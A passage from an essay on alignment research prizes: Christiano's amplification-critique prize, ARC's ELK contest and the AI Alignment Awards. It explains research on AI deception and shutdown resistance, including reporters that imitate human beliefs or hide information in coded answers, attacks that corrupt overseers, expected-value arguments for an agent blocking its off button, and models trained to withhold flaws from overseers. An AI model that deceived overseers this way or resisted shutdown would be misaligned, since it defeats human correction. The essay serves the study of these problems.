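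Others tried to build mentoring into the contest. One suggestion was a smaller prize for the mentor of any newcomer whose entry described significant help from that mentor. This would give experienced researchers a reason to bring friends into the contest, even though those friends would compete with them. But an entrant could name a friend as a mentor even if the friend hadn't helped.

In another version, each person could win a flat prize of a few thousand dollars only once. Past winners could then mentor others and receive a somewhat smaller sum when those people won. The one-win limit would have freed the $24,750 that went to previous winners, but it would also have removed any financial reason for Kosoy to enter the third round. Kosoy's essay is one of the few pieces that the prize is known to have caused.

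Raemon, a regular on LessWrong, doubted that incentives could do much, because most people capable of mentoring were already doing it. Another commenter agreed that senior researchers were the scarcest resource in the field, and thought that paying them to mentor more might even do harm, since they were also needed for research and for evaluating grants. The commenter suggested using their time better, for example by having them mentor teams instead of individuals. Beginners could also help one another, learn general research skills from people in other fields, and start from better introductory material.

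Kosoy then offered about four hours a week to new researchers interested in her agenda or a similar one, and asked how to let them know. Two people told her to write a post. She later worked with mentoring programs as well. The prize had included some teaching from the start, since Slepnev and Mowshowitz commented on drafts. Entrants could benefit from this feedback without winning, so it was the part of the prize closest to a gradual reward.

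### The lessons Mowshowitz promised

Mowshowitz told readers to bother him if he hadn't written up his lessons from the prize within a month. One reader reminded him about twelve hours early to show impatience. The same reader was confused that the three people behind the prize had engaged so little with questions and suggestions, and argued that if alignment was important, finding better ways to fund it should surely be a top priority.

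After more reminders, someone looked through everything Mowshowitz had posted since January, found nothing resembling the promised piece, and asked whether he had ever published it. Nobody in the thread answered, and he probably never published it. His essay *Less Competition, More Meritocracy?* can't be the promised piece, despite its title, because GreaterWrong's archive dates it almost thirteen hours before the closing announcement, and he made the promise after that announcement. Slepnev's short replies are therefore the fullest explanation that either organizer gave for ending the prize.

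### The same argument in 2026

In July 2026, OscarD's *AI safety prizes* made a new case for paying after the fact for the work that achieved the most. Funders wouldn't have to guess who would succeed, and would pay only for results. OscarD considers prizes most useful when nobody can predict the winner, a solution is easy to verify and the prize attracts a lot of attention. If the likely winner is obvious, the funder may as well give that person the money beforehand.

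The AI Alignment Prize did badly by all of these standards. By the second round, two of its three biggest winners had already shown they were likely to win again. Judging was subjective and took up the organizers' time, and publicity had been difficult since the first announcement. OscarD doubts that a solution to alignment can be specified in enough detail for a technical prize, and prefers targets such as hardware for verifying how people use AI chips.

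A commenter called Austin returned to Slepnev's problem, arguing that supporters of prizes underestimate the effort it takes to find entrants and overestimate the importance of a large pot. Austin thought organizers have to pursue likely candidates, make entering easy and give fast feedback. In Austin's view, a book review contest on the blog Astral Codex Ten had been very good at finding talented writers, while some very well-paid prizes from the funder Open Philanthropy had produced less. Austin wanted a yearly "Nobel prize for ai safety" with prestige as the main reward. Another commenter, Chris Leong, replied that money can help a prize acquire prestige in the first place.

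Mowshowitz and Slepnev gave feedback and kept entry very simple but still lost entrants, so those two measures aren't enough. The announcements don't suggest that they systematically recruited individual candidates. OscarD also suggests limiting some prizes to work done outside the leading AI companies, because cash matters more to independent, academic and nonprofit researchers. Such a rule would have changed very little in 2018, because Everitt was the only winner listed with a company and every MIRI researcher would still have qualified.

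## Christiano's contests on his own research problems, 2018 and 2022

In March 2018, while the second round of the AI Alignment Prize was still open, Christiano opened a separate contest with *Prize for probable problems*, offering $10,000 for the best evidence that his own approach to alignment was doomed. Four years later his new organization, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), paid $274,000 for ideas about a single unsolved problem. Unlike the AI Alignment Prize, each of these contests was limited to one question that Christiano needed answered for his own research.

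### The prize for finding a fatal flaw

Christiano's approach was iterated amplification, which uses a team of AI copies to train a more capable AI. A human overseer leads the team, breaks a hard question into easier ones for the copies and combines their answers. The new AI learns to answer as the team would, only faster, and its copies make up the next team. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, improves in a similar way. It searches a small part of the tree of possible moves, trains a network to imitate the result quickly, and uses the network to search deeper. Christiano hoped that if the first overseer was corrigible, every AI in the series would be too.

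Many people favored this approach or something like it, so Christiano wanted to learn about any fatal problem early. Entrants had six weeks, until April 20, to post a link in the comments. They could enter work published before the announcement and submit the same piece to the AI Alignment Prize. Christiano would pick one to three favorites and made "no promise that my decisions will be defensible". He also warned that the contest wasn't meant to be fair. He had not explained his ideas clearly, so critics might find it hard to say what was wrong with them, even if the ideas were hopeless.

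Christiano already knew of many possible problems, so naming one was not enough. The best entry would raise a problem, try the natural ways of fixing it and show that they all failed. When a reader asked how anyone could establish that no fix exists, Christiano pointed to three earlier arguments that had changed his mind, none of which used heavy mathematics. He thought a proof alone was unlikely to convince him, because an informal problem can be formalized in many ways.

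He gave a more definite standard for cost. He wanted the extra cost of making an AI safe to shrink toward zero as a proportion of the total as AI systems became more complex. Evidence that the extra cost would stay at one or ten times the cost of the unsafe version would qualify for the prize. If it grew faster than the cost of the unsafe version, he would consider the approach doomed.

### Langlois on attacking a group

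Eric Langlois won $3,000 for an argument about security amplification, which Christiano had described in *Universality and security amplification*. An attack here is a series of messages that makes a cooperative person or AI stop cooperating. For example, a clever argument might persuade an overseer to sabotage the project. More copies of the overseer wouldn't help, because the same argument would persuade them all.

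Christiano's remedy was to break each question into pieces too simple to contain an attack, through a procedure he called meta-execution. No member of the group ever has to consider anything as complex as the whole question. He defined the complexity of a question Q as

k(Q) = −log μ(Q)

where μ(Q) is the probability that a person making up questions at random, by a certain mixture of methods, would produce Q. Simple questions are the ones that come up often. A piece can be simpler than the question it came from because many different questions lead to it. Someone might ask when an event happened in order to find out whether it caused the Great Depression, or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu.

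Half the time, the imaginary person picks a random question and then a random piece of it. If every question has 16 pieces, a piece is simpler than its parent question as long as the parent accounts for less than 1/32 of all the ways of reaching that piece. Someone who sees only the piece must therefore have less than a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the parent, so each split has to discard about five bits of information.

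The simplest questions must also be safe. Christiano estimated that ten people, each inventing a question every 30 seconds, could test about two million a year. He thought that if they made some effort to look for dangerous questions, they might find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as by random sampling. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ questions contained no attack, but fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰.

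Langlois accepted that small pieces might protect each member of the group, but doubted that they would protect the group as a whole. Meta-execution appeared to be Turing complete, meaning that a suitable arrangement of questions can carry out any computation. A hostile input might therefore amount to a program that the group would run without any member seeing what it did. Hackers do something similar in return-oriented programming, where they make a computer run fragments of its existing code, each harmless in its original place, in an order that does what they want.

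William Saunders added that small pieces might make matters worse, because a member who sees very little is less likely to notice an attack. Langlois's summary was that "what you gain in per-node security you lose in overall system security."

This is a good reason to worry, but it doesn't prove that the method fails, because a system that can carry out any computation need not carry out every computation a stranger gives it. Langlois acknowledged that a particular system built by meta-execution might not be Turing complete, but suspected that any system able to answer general questions would be. Christiano gave the award for an intuition about why the problem was harder than it looked. He gave no award for Langlois's second point, that amplification had no clear advantage over other designs.

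### Dai and Saunders on what small pieces leave out

The largest award, $5,000, went to Wei Dai for *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* and the discussion around it. Later that year Dai also entered the last round of the AI Alignment Prize. Dai's argument begins with a person who speaks French and English. This person can translate a sentence but can't write down everything that translating involves, and can use that knowledge only by reading the sentence. A group in which nobody may read a whole sentence loses that knowledge. Christiano accepted this, and expected that after enough steps the group might not know French at all and would have to consult a dictionary.

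Dai thought the same would happen to corrigibility. To be helpful, people form a picture of the person asking, work out what the request means and balance it against that person's values, while leaving the person in control. They do much of this without being able to explain how. An overseer who sees only fragments would take requests too literally and often not notice that they were ambiguous.

The AI could try to learn these things later from people outside the system, but Dai saw the same difficulty there. If it learns in large pieces, it may expose those people to something that corrupts them, and then learn the corrupted version. If it learns in small pieces, it won't get all the information it needs.

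Christiano replied by distinguishing incompetence from incorrigibility. Suppose a user asks an AI to make some money, and it hacks into a bank without realizing that the user would object. He considered this a failure of competence that would probably be easy to avoid. The AI would be incorrigible if it hid the hacking because it knew the user would stop it. Hiding something takes a deliberate step, and Christiano thought training could prevent such steps more reliably than it could prevent ignorance. His answer leaves the small pieces with less to preserve, but an overseer must still be able to recognize the deliberate steps.

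The discussion also revealed that Dai and another reader had misread one of Christiano's examples. Dai guessed that more than 80% of readers had too, and Christiano admitted that he had been sloppy. The example described a harmless-looking way to break up a task by first asking what the user wants and then asking what behavior is best according to those values. The second question is dangerous because the AI would optimize for its own estimate of the user's values and might resist correction. Christiano recommended asking instead what the AI should do, given its best guess about those values, so that learning more from the user would still count as worthwhile.

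Saunders won $2,000 for *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, which cleared up a similar confusion. He found two overseers in Christiano's writing. The high-bandwidth overseer reads whole questions in ordinary language and has between 15 minutes and a day to work on them. The low-bandwidth overseer may see only inputs from a fixed, limited set. Christiano considered a set of 10⁸ inputs safe, which would let the overseer read two words at a time from a vocabulary of 10,000. Even 10³⁰ inputs would allow only about seven words.

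If the set of inputs is limited, developers could record a person's answer to each one and replace the person with a table. As a test, Saunders suggested that anyone who doubts that many copies of such a table could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth amplification could. He thought people were combining the advantages of both versions. The high-bandwidth overseer is easy to imagine and might be fairly easy to build, but Christiano's confidence was mostly in the low-bandwidth one, which requires people to work out explicitly how to reason in tiny steps. Understanding this made Saunders more nervous about the approach, though he remained somewhat optimistic.

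### What Christiano got for $10,000

Christiano wrote that the contest had clarified his thinking and shown him where he could explain his research better, though he did not give up on iterated amplification. The awards fit his account, since Saunders's was explicitly for a clarification and Dai's was partly for the discussion that had exposed the confusing example.

Many of the other entries also got a reply. One contestant argued that mistakes would add up over a long series of AIs. If each of 20 AIs had a 1% chance of a serious mistake, the chance of at least one would be about 18%. Christiano thought an AI could safely guess wrong about what he wanted if it treated the guess as provisional and did nothing irreversible. But he agreed that developers would need guarantees about situations they couldn't yet sample, and said that training an AI never to make the dangerous kind of mistake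 might be the riskiest part of the scheme. Stuart Armstrong, who had just won money in the AI Alignment Prize, linked to a critique arguing that "preserve alignment" was not a valid concept. Slepnev posted an objection but declined to compete because he was judging the AI Alignment Prize.

Allowing older work made sense because Christiano was paying for information about his plan. An argument from the previous year was as useful to him as a new one if he hadn't seen it or hadn't taken it seriously enough. The dispute over the second round's first prize, about paying for work that would have been done anyway, therefore matters less for this contest.

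### The diamond in the vault

By the end of 2021, Christiano had left OpenAI for ARC (Filan, 2021). He had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI. ARC then consisted of Christiano and Mark Xu, who wrote a long report with Ajeya Cotra on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI to report honestly what it knows when people can't check the answer.

Their main example is a vault with a diamond in it. The vault has so many sensors, traps and other devices that only an AI can operate it. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions. People judge the forecast videos, and the system searches for actions whose videos they would approve of.

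The danger is that some actions let a thief take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera. The video then looks the same as it would if the diamond were safe. Yet the predictor must in some sense contain the information that something has blocked the camera, because otherwise it couldn't have forecast the picture correctly.

The developers therefore train another part, the reporter, to answer questions about what the predictor knows. They can train it only on cases simple enough for people to know the right answer. Two kinds of reporter do equally well on such cases:

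- The direct translator finds the relevant information in the predictor and puts it into words.
- The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that as its answer.

The two reporters differ when people can't tell what happened. If the thief's trick works, the direct translator says the diamond is gone, and the human simulator says it is safe. Even perfect training data doesn't solve this, because both reporters fit it equally well. If the people labeling the data make a single mistake, the human simulator fits better because it makes the same mistake.

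### The builder and the breaker

ARC treated the problem as a game in which a builder proposes a way of training the reporter. A breaker then describes a possible world in which that training would produce the wrong reporter. The breaker's world may be unlikely, but it has to be consistent.

*ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains one exchange from the report. The builder suggests penalizing complicated reporters, on the grounds that the predictor already contains the location of the diamond, so translating it should be simpler than imitating a person's whole train of thought. The breaker replies that the predictor may represent the world as individual atoms. Finding "the diamond" among them could be more complicated than imitating a person, and the penalty would then favor the human simulator.

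The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* made this game the test for entries. An entry had to handle every counterexample already published, so that the breaker would need to assume something new about the world to defeat it. In those counterexamples, direct translation could be arbitrarily complicated, and the human simulator could be arbitrarily simpler and faster. A thief might also replace the camera and controls so completely that nothing anyone did later would reveal it.

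Any proposal that passed earned at least $5,000, even if ARC had already thought of it. ARC offered $50,000 for a proposal that was new to it and either seemed promising enough or took a new idea to break. It also gave smaller awards, totaling $11,000, for four proposals people had made before the contest, including one from John Maxwell, a first-round winner of the AI Alignment Prize.

Entrants could email an outline and, if ARC had time, learn whether it might qualify. The organizers asked for "dumb" questions and said that one major purpose of the contest was to help people understand the problem well enough to contribute. ELK entrants could also check a proposal against the list of counterexamples before submitting it. The AI Alignment Prize had given feedback too, but its judges had no comparable test.

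### Making the reporter useful to another AI

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* grouped proposals by the counterexamples that defeated them. The largest winning group, which included proposals from Maxwell and from a team with Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind, developed through several rounds of the game.

The human simulator gives the same answers whenever the video is the same, whereas the direct translator's answers depend on what really happened. A builder might therefore reward reporters whose answers vary more. The breaker's counterexample is a reporter that varies its answers at random, using the predictor's internal state as a source of randomness to choose any story that fits the video. ARC had already published this counterexample, so the best proposals of this type received only an honorable mention.

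Because random answers are hard for anyone to use, the winners proposed rewarding the reporter for useful ones. They would train a second AI to reconstruct the predictor's internal state from the reporter's answers, and reward the reporter when the second AI succeeded. Truthful answers about the diamond and the camera should help the second AI do this.

Unfortunately, a secret code might help more than truthful answers. The reporter could pass on information through its choice of words, or through its answers to questions that people can't answer. Suppose there are 100 independent yes-or-no questions, each with a 90% chance that the true answer is "yes". Truthful answers then carry about 47 bits of information, because most of them are predictable. A reporter that isn't limited to truthful answers can send up to 100 bits, so the reward favors the code. ARC believed that channels like these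 are almost always available, and it also gave only an honorable mention to proposals that failed because of them.

Many entrants had anticipated this and removed the choice of wording, allowed only a few possible answers and required the answers to be consistent with each other. The breaker then has to find facts that neither the video nor the other answers determine, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. A builder can exclude questions about the moon, but where people suspect tampering, the video leaves many relevant details open. Even the answer to whether someone has tampered with the camera can hide information. ARC considered this a substantial extra assumption about the world, so it awarded prizes to proposals that forced the breaker to make it.

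Sam Marks won $20,000 in the first batch of decisions, and is the only winner listed for a different idea. Training could penalize a reporter whose answers jump when the predictor's internal state changes only a little. For example, a thief might raise a screen in front of the camera in one second, then try again in half a second, then a quarter, until the screen goes up between two frames. Hardly anything changes between the last two attempts, and the direct translator's answers hardly change either, but the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". The breaker replies that the predictor may store its knowledge as something like sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence is a small change that reverses its meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would jump too.

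### 197 proposals

ARC received 197 proposals in January and February 2022. It awarded 32 prizes of between $5,000 and $20,000, averaging about $7,800, and gave another 24 proposals honorable mentions of $1,000 each. No proposal won the $50,000. More than a quarter of all proposals won something, and the total of $274,000 was more than four times what the AI Alignment Prize had paid in all its rounds.

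The Alignment Research Center was surprised by the number and quality of the proposals, some of which contained tricks or counterexamples new to it. But most explored approaches its researchers had also considered, and the researchers had underestimated how similar the entries would be. They also acknowledged making many fuzzy judgment calls and applying slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest.

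This was an expensive way to buy new research. The repetition is less of a failure if the aim was to find people who could do such research. When many people independently arrive at ideas a research group has already tried, the group learns that they can follow its reasoning. It also gets some evidence that it hasn't missed an easy solution, though that evidence comes only from people who had read the group's own description of the problem.

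ELK drew almost twice as many entries as all four rounds of the AI Alignment Prize combined, but it offered more money, and the field had grown since 2018. The narrow question may have helped too, but these results aren't enough to separate its effect from the other causes.

### Who entered

According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, 25 people had submitted 30 proposals by January 14. They received $70,000.

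| First-round winner | Award |
|---|---|
| Sam Marks | $20,000 |
| Dmitrii Krasheninnikov | $10,000 |
| Scott Viteri | $10,000 |
| Jacob Hilton | $10,000 |
| "P", who asked to stay anonymous | $10,000 |
| Maria Shakhova | $5,000 |
| Jacob Hilton and Holly Mandel | $5,000 |

David Dalrymple, who had received $5,000 for earlier work, thought Viteri should also get part of that award. In a comment under *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, he estimated that he would have been half as likely to have his idea without reading a comment by Viteri. He divided the credit by Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each person adds over every order in which they could have joined. Viteri's comment added nothing alone, but raised Dalrymple's chance of success from one half to one. The average of 0 and 1/2 is 1/4, so Dalrymple suggested giving Viteri a quarter of the award, or $1,250,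 and he believed that ARC had done so. During the AI Alignment Prize, a reader had asked for some way to credit people whose entries others built on, and Dalrymple's method was a fairly simple one.

Several later winners were already well established in the field, including Krakovna's team and Abram Demski of MIRI. Demski, who had shared a first prize in the AI Alignment Prize, won for a proposal about using the reporter to make changes inside the predictor. An open contest with a clear test still attracted experienced people, but the 32 prizes left more room for others than there had been in 2018.

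Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, would have received $15,000 in the first round but was ineligible because he was on ARC's board. In *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, he wrote that the contest existed mostly to find researchers for ARC to hire. ARC was worried that good candidates were ruling themselves out because they overestimated how much experience they needed. Karnofsky recommended entering even to people who would never work there, because spending a few days on one problem would improve their judgment about how hard alignment is. However, he expected most entrants to find the contest confusing and to spend more than half their time trying to understand the rules.

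He estimated that he had spent 20 to 30 hours, about half of it before he had anything likely to qualify. He had almost no formal technical education but had discussed AI at length with Christiano and others. Cotra thought that if she had started with the finished report, she would have needed about 20 hours for an even chance of winning $5,000. That comes to an average of 40 hours per prize, or $125 an hour, before counting the chance of a larger award.

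An ARC employee estimated how long people should need if they used the contest to test their fit for alignment research. Someone with a degree in mathematics or computer science and no background in alignment would look promising if they produced a decent proposal after about 30 hours, divided equally between reading, resolving confusions and inventing. Someone who had already thought a lot about alignment should need between two and eight hours. The employee stressed that failing proved nothing, since a good researcher could also fail. One unsuccessful entrant, who had pursued ideas that seemed to lead nowhere, was unsure what this meant for their fitness for the field but had learned some basics of machine learning.

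### The test and the people it selected

Karnofsky liked the builder-and-breaker method because theoretical alignment research otherwise offers little feedback, and people can spend years on insights that lead nowhere. If one counterexample is enough to reject an idea, researchers can test and discard many ideas quickly. Some participants found this standard strange and would rather have ranked proposals by how much each reduced the chance of a dishonest AI, since a method that works in most realistic cases is valuable even if it fails in a contrived one.

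The critics are right about choosing a method to use on a real system. In a contest, though, the strict rule lets a judge tell entrants exactly why they lost. It also favors people who enjoy inventing and defeating strange cases, which suited ARC because the job involved the same work. A lab looking for people to run experiments would have learned less from the results.

Hilton's later career is the clearest success for ARC. He is now its vice president of research, according to *Returning to ARC*. But he probably didn't need a contest to bring him into alignment, because in the year of the contest he co-wrote the study on over-optimizing a reward model described under the first round of the AI Alignment Prize. ARC did not mention hiring when it announced the results.

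The contest also influenced people who won no prize. It became one of the main topics of conversation among people interested in AI safety in Berkeley, and some held weekend retreats about it. One participant invited a friend to Berkeley to work on ELK. The friend moved there to learn technical safety research and later became a research resident at the AI company Anthropic. She might have entered the field anyway, but the participant thought the contest led her to do so considerably sooner. Others were left unsure how solving ELK would fit into a larger plan for safe AI, which the report did little to explain.

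### ELK research in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now work on ELK mostly through experiments with language models. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) describes how one group in 2023 trained models to make systematic mistakes in certain contexts, for example whenever the name "Bob" appeared. The group found that simple classifiers could often still recover the right answer from activity in the models' middle layers. This suggests that a model can hold correct information while giving a wrong answer, as the vault example assumes. But the researchers had created the mistakes and knew the right answers, which makes the task easier than the one ARC set.

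Other methods try to get accurate answers without any human labels, which also removes human mistakes for a model to copy. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes one that matched or exceeded human supervision on a range of tasks, including training a general-purpose assistant. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) warns that the data may contain another feature that is more prominent to the model than truth and that people cannot detect. The method could then pick out that feature instead, which might be what a person would believe, and so produce a human simulator again.

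*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) closely resembles one of the unsuccessful contest ideas. It proposes training a model under many labeled levels of oversight, then asking it to behave as if an ideal evaluator were checking. In 2022, entrants suggested labeling training data by the quality of the overseer and extrapolating to a very good one. ARC's counterexample was a model that learns what kinds of overseer produced the data and behaves badly when told to expect an overseer that could not have produced it. This may not happen in practice, but better results at the oversight levels used in training would not rule it out.

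Researchers are also developing better tests. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke (2026) trained models to find security flaws in code and withhold them when they judged that the overseer didn't know the answer. A useful test model must also resist attempts to extract the information and keep the ability it is hiding, or there is nothing left to elicit. Finke's strongest model resisted extraction much better than earlier ones, while still withholding flaws selectively and keeping its ability to find them.

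The theoretical problem remains open in the form ARC posed it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formalizes it as the search for a training strategy that produces a capable AI that honestly reports its beliefs. The paper proves impossibility results but still encourages experimental researchers to propose solutions for the most advanced AI systems. Anthropic named ELK among the tasks that are hard to supervise, which it contrasted with problems that have public benchmarks, when explaining in 2026 why it was automating research on some alignment failures first.

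The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has moved to a more general version of the question. Christiano has returned as executive director after a period away. He wants to find mechanistic explanations of what neural networks do and use them to detect misalignment. A researcher who first interned at ARC in 2022 described its theoretical progress in 2025 as the fastest since then. David Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, has written a series of posts about the remaining obstacles.

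## The AI Alignment Awards, 2022–2023: a contest advertised to outsiders

The AI Alignment Awards, two contests funded by Open Philanthropy, opened in November 2022, nine months after ARC stopped taking ELK proposals. One contest was about goal misgeneralization and the other about the shutdown problem. In *Announcing AI Alignment Awards*, the organizers wrote that entrants needed no experience in AI safety, and told people without any that "you're our main target audience." They asked readers to share the announcement with student mailing lists and friends who were good at puzzles. An exceptional entry could win up to $100,000, but the organizers expected most prizes to be between $1,000 and $20,000.

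Entrants began by submitting 500 words. The organizers planned to give feedback on promising entries and often ask for a longer version, so that people wouldn't spend weeks on proofs or experiments for an idea with no chance. They later moved the deadline from March 1 to May 1, 2023. Junior researchers screened the entries and passed the best to Nate Soares of MIRI, Richard Ngo of OpenAI and John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher. An early version of the rules, which the organizers replaced, gave half the marks for how well a proposal addressed the problem, a quarter for understanding the problem and a quarter for explaining the proposal's limitations.

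The contests drew 118 submissions, and seven won final prizes.

| Problem | Winner | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Elliott Thornley | $16,000 |
| Shutdown | Maximilian Snyder | $11,000 |
| Shutdown | Ethan Perez, Sam Ringer, Kamile Lukosiute and Karina Nguyen | $6,000 |
| Shutdown | Elliot Nelson | $6,000 |
| Goal misgeneralization | Thane Ruthenis | $11,000 |
| Goal misgeneralization | Pedro Afonso Oitavén de Sousa | $6,000 |
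| Goal misgeneralization | Paul de Font-Reaulx | $5,000 |

These add up to $61,000, almost exactly what the AI Alignment Prize had paid in four rounds. *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* (Akash, 2023) also reports five honorable mentions of $1,000 but lists six people, one of them anonymous.

### The two problems

Goal misgeneralization happens when an AI stays capable in unfamiliar conditions but pursues the wrong goal. Lauro Langosco, who helped judge the contest, had studied this with colleagues in a video game. They rewarded an agent for reaching a coin, which during training always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged obstacles skillfully but ran past the coin to the end of the level.

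The shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. An agent that tries to cause its own shutdown is a problem because it may misbehave on purpose to make people press the button. The shutdown problem is narrower than corrigibility, which also covers behavior such as repairing broken safety measures and not deceiving the programmers.

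### Why useful agents care about the button

Thornley's entry contained two theorems about this difficulty. The published version, Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, has three. In the setting for the first, an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent the pressing or try to cause it. Suppose it expects to earn $10 if it keeps running and $6 if it shuts down, and the chance of a press is 50% if it does nothing, 10% if it interferes and 90% if it invites a press. Its average earnings are then:

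- leave: 0.5 × $10 + 0.5 × $6 = $8.00
- prevent: 0.9 × $10 + 0.1 × $6 = $9.60
- cause: 0.1 × $10 + 0.9 × $6 = $6.40

An agent that wants as much money as possible will interfere. Soares and colleagues proved results of this kind in 2015 for agents that maximize expected utility. Thornley's results need weaker assumptions, so they can apply even to an agent that isn't a perfect maximizer.

That leaves the possibility of an agent that doesn't care whether it shuts down. According to the second theorem, agents that discriminate finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often care. *The Shutdown Problem*, a later and shorter version of the entry, has a simple proof of the main point. The proof assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent.

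Suppose an agent can have a long run that earns $9, a long run that earns $7 or a short run that earns $5. A useful agent must prefer the $9 long run to the $7 one. If it is indifferent between the short run and the $7 long run, it must prefer the $9 long run to the short one, which gives it a reason to prevent shutdown. If it is indifferent between the short run and the $9 long run, it must prefer the short run to the $7 long run, which gives it a reason to cause shutdown. If long runs could earn any whole number of dollars from 1 to 100, the agent could be indifferent between the short run and at most one of them.

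According to the third theorem, agents patient enough to be useful will give up something now to influence whether the button is pressed later, and more patient agents will give up more.

Thornley thought that training the agent never to touch the button was worth trying but unreliable, because the agent might learn to avoid only the kinds of interference that its trainers had noticed and punished. He preferred to use the theorems as a guide. A safe agent has to violate at least one of their conditions, so researchers can look for one that they could train an agent to violate, and Thornley chose completeness.

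### Preferences with gaps

People sometimes have incomplete preferences. Someone choosing between two identical envelopes with $3 in each is indifferent, and adding a dollar to either would settle the choice. Someone torn between a career as an accountant and one as a clown may still be torn after the accounting firm raises its offer by a dollar. Thornley calls the second case a preferential gap.

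He proposes giving an agent such a gap between every pair of runs that differ in length. The agent would still prefer $9 to $7 when both runs are equally long, but no amount of money would make it reliably choose a longer run over a shorter one, or the reverse. He calls this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). The agent is not strictly indifferent to when it is shut down, because a small bonus would break indifference.

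In practice an agent can usually change only the chance of an early shutdown. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) therefore proves that POST, together with some other conditions, leads to what he calls Neutrality. A neutral agent never gives anything up to make one run length more likely than another. In the following example, blocking the button costs the agent $1.

| Action | Earnings if it shuts down early | Earnings if it shuts down late | Chance of early shutdown | Average |
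|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | $1 | $3 | 90% | $1.20 |
| Block the button | $0 | $2 | 10% | $1.80 |

An agent that maximizes its average earnings blocks the button. A neutral agent compares the actions separately for early and late shutdown. Leaving the button alone earns $1 more in either case, so the agent leaves it alone. This works only if interfering costs something. When it is free, Neutrality doesn't settle the choice, so people have to make sure that interfering always costs at least a little.

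Soares praised the entry for breaking the shutdown problem into assumptions and arguing about which ones to weaken. He would have preferred a shorter entry with more on what follows from giving up standard axioms of rational choice. Wentworth and David Lorell raised one such consequence. An agent with gaps in its preferences might trade the accountant's job for the clown's, then trade back for the accountant's job at a lower salary, ending up worse off than it started. Sami Petersen responded in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, written during a 2023 mentoring program, by proving that such agents can choose in ways that avoid these losses.

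Another objection is that a neutral agent might build a second agent that isn't neutral. In the discussion of later experiments, a defender of the proposal conceded that POST alone doesn't rule this out. However, a neutral agent wouldn't give up anything to hide the project, since hiding it would only delay shutdown, so people would have a good chance of noticing. If the agent copied itself exactly, the copy would also be neutral.

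### Snyder's circle

Snyder proved that two reasonable-looking conditions conflict. The first, "sane pure bets", says that if two actions carry the same chance of shutdown, the agent should prefer the one with higher expected utility. The second, "weak indifference", says that if one action has higher expected utility than another both when shutdown happens and when it doesn't, the agent should prefer it, regardless of how either action affects the chance of shutdown.

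Four actions are enough to produce the conflict. These numbers are one example:

| Action | Chance of shutdown | Score with shutdown | Score without shutdown | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| C | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| D | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |

1. A and B carry the same chance of shutdown and A has the higher average, so sane pure bets favors A over B.
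2. B beats C with shutdown (1 against 0) and without it (11 against 10), so weak indifference favors B over C.
3. C and D carry the same chance of shutdown and C has the higher average, so sane pure bets favors C over D.
4. D beats A with shutdown (11 against 10) and without it (1 against 0), so weak indifference favors D over A.

The agent prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, so it has no best choice, and someone could lead it around this cycle forever. Snyder showed that a similar case exists for every nontrivial utility function, so any solution to the shutdown problem must violate one of the conditions. Soares expected the result to be useful for checking proposals, by asking which condition each one violates and why.

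The check can be applied to Thornley's proposal. Neutrality is very close to weak indifference, so a neutral agent has to give up sane pure bets. It must fail to prefer A to B, or C to D, even though the better action scores 9 on average instead of 2 and leaves the chance of shutdown unchanged. This makes the agent less useful, although the example is extreme.

### From the contest entry to trained models

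Thornley's entry also included a training method. The trainer puts the agent in the same environment many times and pays it less for a run length it has already chosen often. In later work the reward for each run is

reward = λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) · (score / best possible score for that length)

Here i is the number of the current run, n is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of lengths available, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent has chosen the long one four times in a row. On the fifth run, the agent's maximum reward is 0.9² = 0.81 if it chooses the long length and 0.9⁻² ≈ 1.23 if it chooses the short one. Over time, the agent does better by choosing the lengths equally often and performing well at whichever it chooses.

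*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) tested this on simple agents that collected coins in small grid worlds, where pressing a button delayed shutdown. The agents learned to vary the length of their runs and to collect coins effectively at each length. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) moved to neural networks and language models. On new levels, its grid-world agents scored 0.74 on a measure of how well an agent does at its chosen length, while agents with an ordinary reward scored 0.67 or less. The researchers suspect that choosing at random kept the agents from memorizing the training levels.

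In October 2026 the team found that the order of the answer options had partly driven its earlier language-model results, so it repeated the work with larger models and shuffled options. The updated *Towards shutdownable agents* contains the new figures. In one test, a model has to write a legal brief and faces a 65% chance of early shutdown. It can lower this to 25% by spending time on a script, but the brief then scores two points less whether shutdown comes early or late. The average score still rises from 5.1 to 5.5, so a model that maximizes its average score writes the script, while a neutral one doesn't.

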